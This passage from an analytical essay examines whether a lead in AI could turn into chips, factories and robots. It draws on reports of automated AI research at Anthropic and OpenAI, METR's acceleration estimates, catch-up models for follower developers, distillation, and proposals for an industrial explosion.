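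So far developers have expanded quickly by outbidding other users of AI chips. The five developers in the table above used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20%. Epoch calculates that if the two started with 20% and kept quadrupling their capacity each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

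The two would then have few other users left to outbid, and could grow only about as fast as factories produced chips. Chip manufacturing would be the bottleneck, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it already is. At that point, owning data centres would help a developer less than having reserved chip production capacity. Switching between Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips would not avoid the shortage, because TSMC makes all three.

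## Whether a lead in AI could produce its own complements

EMI's scanner could help pay for a sales force and a factory, but it could not recruit the one or design the other. AI models already do some of the work of developing better models, and later ones may design chips and direct robots. A developer that was slightly ahead might therefore use its model to produce the complementary assets it lacked. The argument has five steps:

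1. A developer uses its best model to speed up its own AI research.
2. The research produces a better model, which speeds up research further, and competitors with weaker models fall behind.
3. The developer earns more than its competitors and buys more chips.
4. Its models improve chips and the factories that make them.
5. Its models direct workers, and later robots, that build power stations, chip plants and more robots.

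Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) applies the first two steps to countries. American developers have more chips, so they can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their models will increasingly do this research themselves. The paper suggests that if the United States stops chip smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, its models could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead still growing. In the paper's other scenario, Chinese models stay a few months behind and China gains by adopting them faster.

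Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the restrictions it proposes. Its argument also starts from a large American lead in chips, so it mainly describes how a complementary asset could produce a technical lead. That is easier to believe than a technical lead producing the asset.

### A loop in AI research

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. Even without extra chips, it would improve the algorithms it runs on, become a better researcher and improve them again. However, each improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

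Suppose that each doubling in the quality of a developer's software doubles the research its AI can do, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long later doublings take, depending on how quickly the research gets harder.

| | Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Each doubling takes 3 times as much work as the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
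| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 7 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 41 months |

Progress speeds up if each improvement takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson think past research suggests progress could speed up. But AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress the researchers would have made without the extra chips.

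Another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates the loop with computing capacity held constant. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. It estimates about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. By the paper's own account, these results depend heavily on guesswork.

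At three times the old pace, a four-month lead represents what used to be a year of progress. But a competitor that can start the same loop four months later will still be only four months behind. The lead will grow beyond four months only if the competitor cannot start the loop or runs it more slowly.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track AI's part in developing its successors. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic grouped about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from none to full autonomy.

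By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude collaborated or took a larger role in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude rated its own contribution, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share. A quarter of the work could also account for much less than a quarter of the progress if people still made the hardest decisions.

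People may not keep making those decisions for long. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August these agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

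*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, which are more informative because they measure success. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

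### Whether the research is getting faster

Neither company's figures show how much faster the models improve as a result. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic between August and October, using internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports as the main result that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

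METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's view in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has methods its competitors lack and could use.

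A burst of progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace had already risen by 90% in April 2024, at about the time developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first of these models, and several other developers followed within months. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the acceleration METR measured was in addition to most of the one Epoch AI found.

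Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. But according to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speedup so far comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

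### Whether research needs more chips

An AI researcher who thinks faster must still wait for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for planning and programming and four for running experiments. If AI does the planning and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would take four weeks, so it could never be more than 2.5 times as fast. Any further gain would require more chips, or experiments that use less computing power.

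Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Events at OpenAI in August suggest that researchers there had more experiments to run than their chips could handle. OpenAI found early signs that its new model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted it to more secure systems. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to training experiments on Astra fell by 59%, but researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2%.

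METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it had measured. These findings are compatible with a need for chips, because Anthropic's computing capacity was growing rapidly and its record cannot show what would have happened if that capacity had stayed fixed.

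In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson think developers could get round both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. They point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI might keep reducing the number of chips each one needs. This would ease the compute limit but not remove it. Even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, the pace depends only on compute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

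Automated researchers also run on chips. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.75 million, five times what Epoch AI says a junior research scientist there earns. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the highest bills had reached $23,000 a day by November. Replacing people with AI therefore makes compute a larger share of the cost of research.

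Automated AI research could help companies that have many chips but weaker models, as Meta did in early 2026, because they could use their chips to run AI researchers. They would need a good enough model to start with, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports quick gains in the research abilities of public models. The owners of complementary assets could then produce the innovation themselves.

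### A model in which followers catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose spending grows much faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. With *C* arithmetic operations of training, they estimate

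*loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C*^(−0.155)

No model can get below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the rest.

They compare a leader with a follower that always spends $1,000 on training. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year for both. Better algorithms, which both can use, make the same hardware go 2.8 times as far each year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Their formula gives these results:

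| Years | Leader's training budget | Follower's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the follower by a growing margin. It shrinks because the leader has almost reached the limit while the follower is still approaching it.

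Given the argument about automated research, the weakest assumption is that both developers have the same algorithms. If the leader's AI discovers better ones and the leader keeps them secret, the follower improves more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model applies to AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human text, as reasoning models partly do. Their evidence is mixed. Among models that cost about the same to run, the best soon came close to the leaders on benchmarks, but the gap was constant or growing among models of about the same size.

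Loss may also be the wrong measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, proves that developers converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely.

To see why, suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. The leader makes half as many mistakes per step as the follower, and both improve tenfold.

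| | Mistakes per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Follower, now | 0.2% | 98.0% | 346 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.02% | 99.8% | 3,465 steps |

The leader's advantage almost disappears on short tasks. On long ones, the leader can still do twice as much, and the difference grows from about 350 steps to about 3,500. Keeping this advantage requires a large increase in training compute, roughly 90 times as much to halve the mistakes.

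Which measure matters depends on the job. A customer who wants short emails translated will soon find every model good enough. A company that wants a model to run a six-month research project will pay for one that can handle longer tasks. In a contest, even a small advantage can decide the result. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program adds little against people, but it can still beat a weaker program. AI research is a long task with competitors, so the leader may keep its advantage there after models become equal at most other work.

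Even if countries converge in the long run, the gap between them could also be wide for several years. A country could use a temporary lead before it disappeared, although the United States made little visible political gain from its four years of atomic monopoly.

### How followers have kept up

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from their models' answers.

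Epoch doubts that poorer developers can out-invent the leaders, because the leaders can test more ideas and pay their researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Still, a shortage of chips does push the poorer developers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced several important ideas.

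Copying is faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, especially when a competitor publishes its model. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

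Distillation helps followers most. Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that it lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but probably not to close it. The distilled model also has to be fairly large to perform well. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of advanced science questions, while a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62% and one about 25 times smaller scored 34%.

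Some tests barely show what a smaller model loses. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had probably distilled from it, only about 56% of the time. They preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one by the same margin in the public votes of March 2026. Voters may therefore see a distilled model as nearly equal even when it is much worse at harder work.

Epoch concludes that followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference. It adds that leaders could use more copies of better models in their research, which might widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Followers also get some of this benefit, because they can use the leaders' public models in their own research. Anthropic's *2028* objects that Chinese developers do this.

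### Models that developers keep to themselves

A leader can prevent both distillation and rented help by not releasing its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. One partner, Mozilla, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser that month than in all of 2025.

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that published comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. Suppose a leader uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models at once. If the follower's public model is four months behind the leader's public model, it is seven months behind the model the leader uses for its research. If progress were twice as fast as before, those seven months would equal 14 months of progress at the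 earlier pace.

The public gap could also be larger than the real one, because a follower may hold back its best model too. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep theirs private. This applies less to followers that publish everything. Holding a model back also costs money, so a developer that needs revenue to pay for chips cannot keep its best model off the market for long unless the model earns or saves more inside the company than customers would pay for it.

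### From better models to chip plants and robots

The third step of the argument has partly happened. Good models have brought OpenAI and Anthropic the money to rent huge numbers of chips, but both companies still depend on their suppliers.

Chip-making will be harder to obtain. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten semiconductor research, but a company with a better chip design still needs someone to manufacture it. TSMC makes the main American AI chips. A new plant takes years to build and needs know-how that nobody has fully written down. China has spent heavily on its chip industry since before the American export controls, yet *2028* cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI that could supply the missing know-how would be worth more to China than to the United States, if Chinese developers had it too.

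In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could then transform physical production in what they call an industrial explosion. At first, AI would tell human workers what to do and teach them how. They think this could raise output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would build factories that made more robots, and the system might double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

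The first stage is the most plausible in the near future because it needs no advanced robots, but it does need permission to build, and managers and workers who will take instructions from AI. The second stage depends on robots far more capable than today's, which fail at most household tasks.

A country that already has many factories would also start with an advantage. In 2024 China installed almost nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. If the two countries' starting stocks were roughly in that proportion, and robots doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about three years to draw level. That is longer than even the lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028. With a shorter lead, the United States would have to use AI to make robots multiply faster, or stop China from getting the same software.

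### What would show a lead turning into assets

Several of these steps should leave evidence that outsiders can see.

| What to observe | A lead is producing assets if | Followers are keeping up if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to match a new ability on private tests | It grows from months to a year or more | It stays at a few months or falls |
| Progress when a developer's compute stops growing quickly | It continues to accelerate | It slows as experiments wait for chips |
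| Companies with many chips and weaker models | They fall further behind | They catch up by using AI researchers |
| Money from better models | The developer keeps it and gains chip plants or reserved production | Chip owners take more of it in higher prices |
| Time to build chip plants and power stations | It falls sharply for the leader alone | It stays the same or falls for everyone |

The first observation has to include unreleased models, so it depends on developers giving outside testers access to them. It also needs tests of long, difficult work, because scores on easy tests will converge no matter who is ahead.

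The second would best show which side is right. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep expanding their computing capacity faster than the world total grows for many more years. If their models keep improving at an accelerating pace after that expansion slows, better software will have made up for some of the chips they could not get.
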